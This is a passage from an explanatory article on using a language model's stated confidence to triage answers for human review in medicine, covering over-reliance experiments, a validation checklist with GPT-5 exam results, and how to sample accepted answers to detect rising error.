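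Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. In the version with automatic answers, it raised accuracy with AI from 7% to 14%. That was still about half of the 27% that people managed alone. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it.

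The version with automatic answers is the most similar to triage, where accepted answers simply appear. But in a sensible system most accepted answers would be right, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people rely on AI in the same way when it is usually right. Reliable advice could make people even less watchful, or it could give them enough experience of the subject to notice an odd answer. The participants were also ordinary internet users answering trivia for small sums, not doctors responsible for a patient.

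An IBM Think article on the experiments notes that they did not test safeguards such as uncertainty labels or required human review, so they can't show whether a "3" beside a wrong answer would have made people hesitate. They do suggest that nobody should count on users to find the mistakes that a filter accepts. The study of clinicians also suggests this, since their accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when they saw wrong predictions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites further evidence that biased or overconfident AI output makes clinicians less accurate, even when they have been trained in how AI works.

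### Requirements and tests

Anyone planning to use stated confidence for triage can test most of the system's requirements before it handles a real case. The last column shows how GPT-5 did on the three exams with published ratings if reviewers check every answer rated below 5.

| Requirement | Test | GPT-5 on the Polish exams |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings vary | Count the answers at each rating | 66% to 95% of the answers on each exam had the same rating |
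| They separate right answers from wrong ones | Compare the mistakes caught with a random review of the same size | 35 caught, against about 22 at random |
| Few accepted answers are wrong | Check accepted answers against a trusted key | 17% to 23% wrong |
| The cutoff suits local cases | Choose it on one set of cases and check it on another | Not tested |
| Results are stable | Repeat with new chats, other wordings and each new version | Not tested |
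| Reviewers can keep up | Compare the number of referrals with the time available | 5% to 34% of answers referred |
| Performance lasts | Keep checking a random sample of accepted answers | Not tested |

Showing with 95% confidence that the remaining error among accepted answers is below 5% takes about 60 accepted answers with no mistakes, or about 125 with two. Because the test counts only accepted answers, a system with 50% coverage needs twice as many cases in total. An expert has to establish the right answer for every case. The cases must also come from the place where the system will run, because the brain scan study shows how much the mix of patients matters.

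Overall figures can also hide a group for which the system works badly. *OmniMed-Jev* cites evidence that confidence can be unreliable for rare conditions even when the average calibration error is small, and that letting a model abstain can then do harm. The mistakes that the system accepts on rare conditions therefore need to be counted separately, although collecting enough cases may take a long time.

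*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, a commentary on an AI tool for writing medical guidelines, recommends validating a model's confidence before using it to decide what people review. It suggests comparing the confidence with an expert panel's judgements, or using disagreement between repeated answers or between models. It also calls for systematic testing of prompts and a record of versions. The exam results support validating confidence first. On the infectious diseases exam, a hospital that reviewed every answer with a confidence below 5 would have had ten times as much to review after switching from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1, even though the number of mistakes was almost the same.

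When many answers share a rating, reviewers with limited time also can't tell which to check first. Suppose the staff can review only 24 of the 118 balneology answers. The ratings put 37 answers in the queue but don't rank them. Choosing 24 of those 37 at random would catch about 10 of the 35 mistakes. A finer signal, such as the token probability of the answer, could rank them.

Any estimate of the time a triage system saves also has to count the time people spend checking its output. *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening* argues that estimates for literature reviews should include both this checking and the time spent on prompts, cutoffs and pilot runs. In a small project, this preparation can use up most of the time saved. Sending too much to people is also a mistake. The commentary on guidelines warns that a system that abstains too readily could suppress well-supported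 recommendations and delay care.

Once the system is running, reviewers see only the answers it refers to them. If it starts accepting more mistakes, their queue may stay the same length or get shorter. To notice the change, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted answers too, because users won't complain about mistakes they believe.

The sample has to be large enough to reveal a change in the remaining error. Checking 50 answers a week would find an average of 2.5 mistakes if the remaining error is 5%, and five if it is 10%. Chance could easily explain that difference in a single week. Over four weeks the averages are 10 and 20, which are much easier to tell apart. If the remaining error doubles, it could take about a month to notice. By then, a system that accepts 1,000 answers a week would have passed on about 200 extra mistakes.
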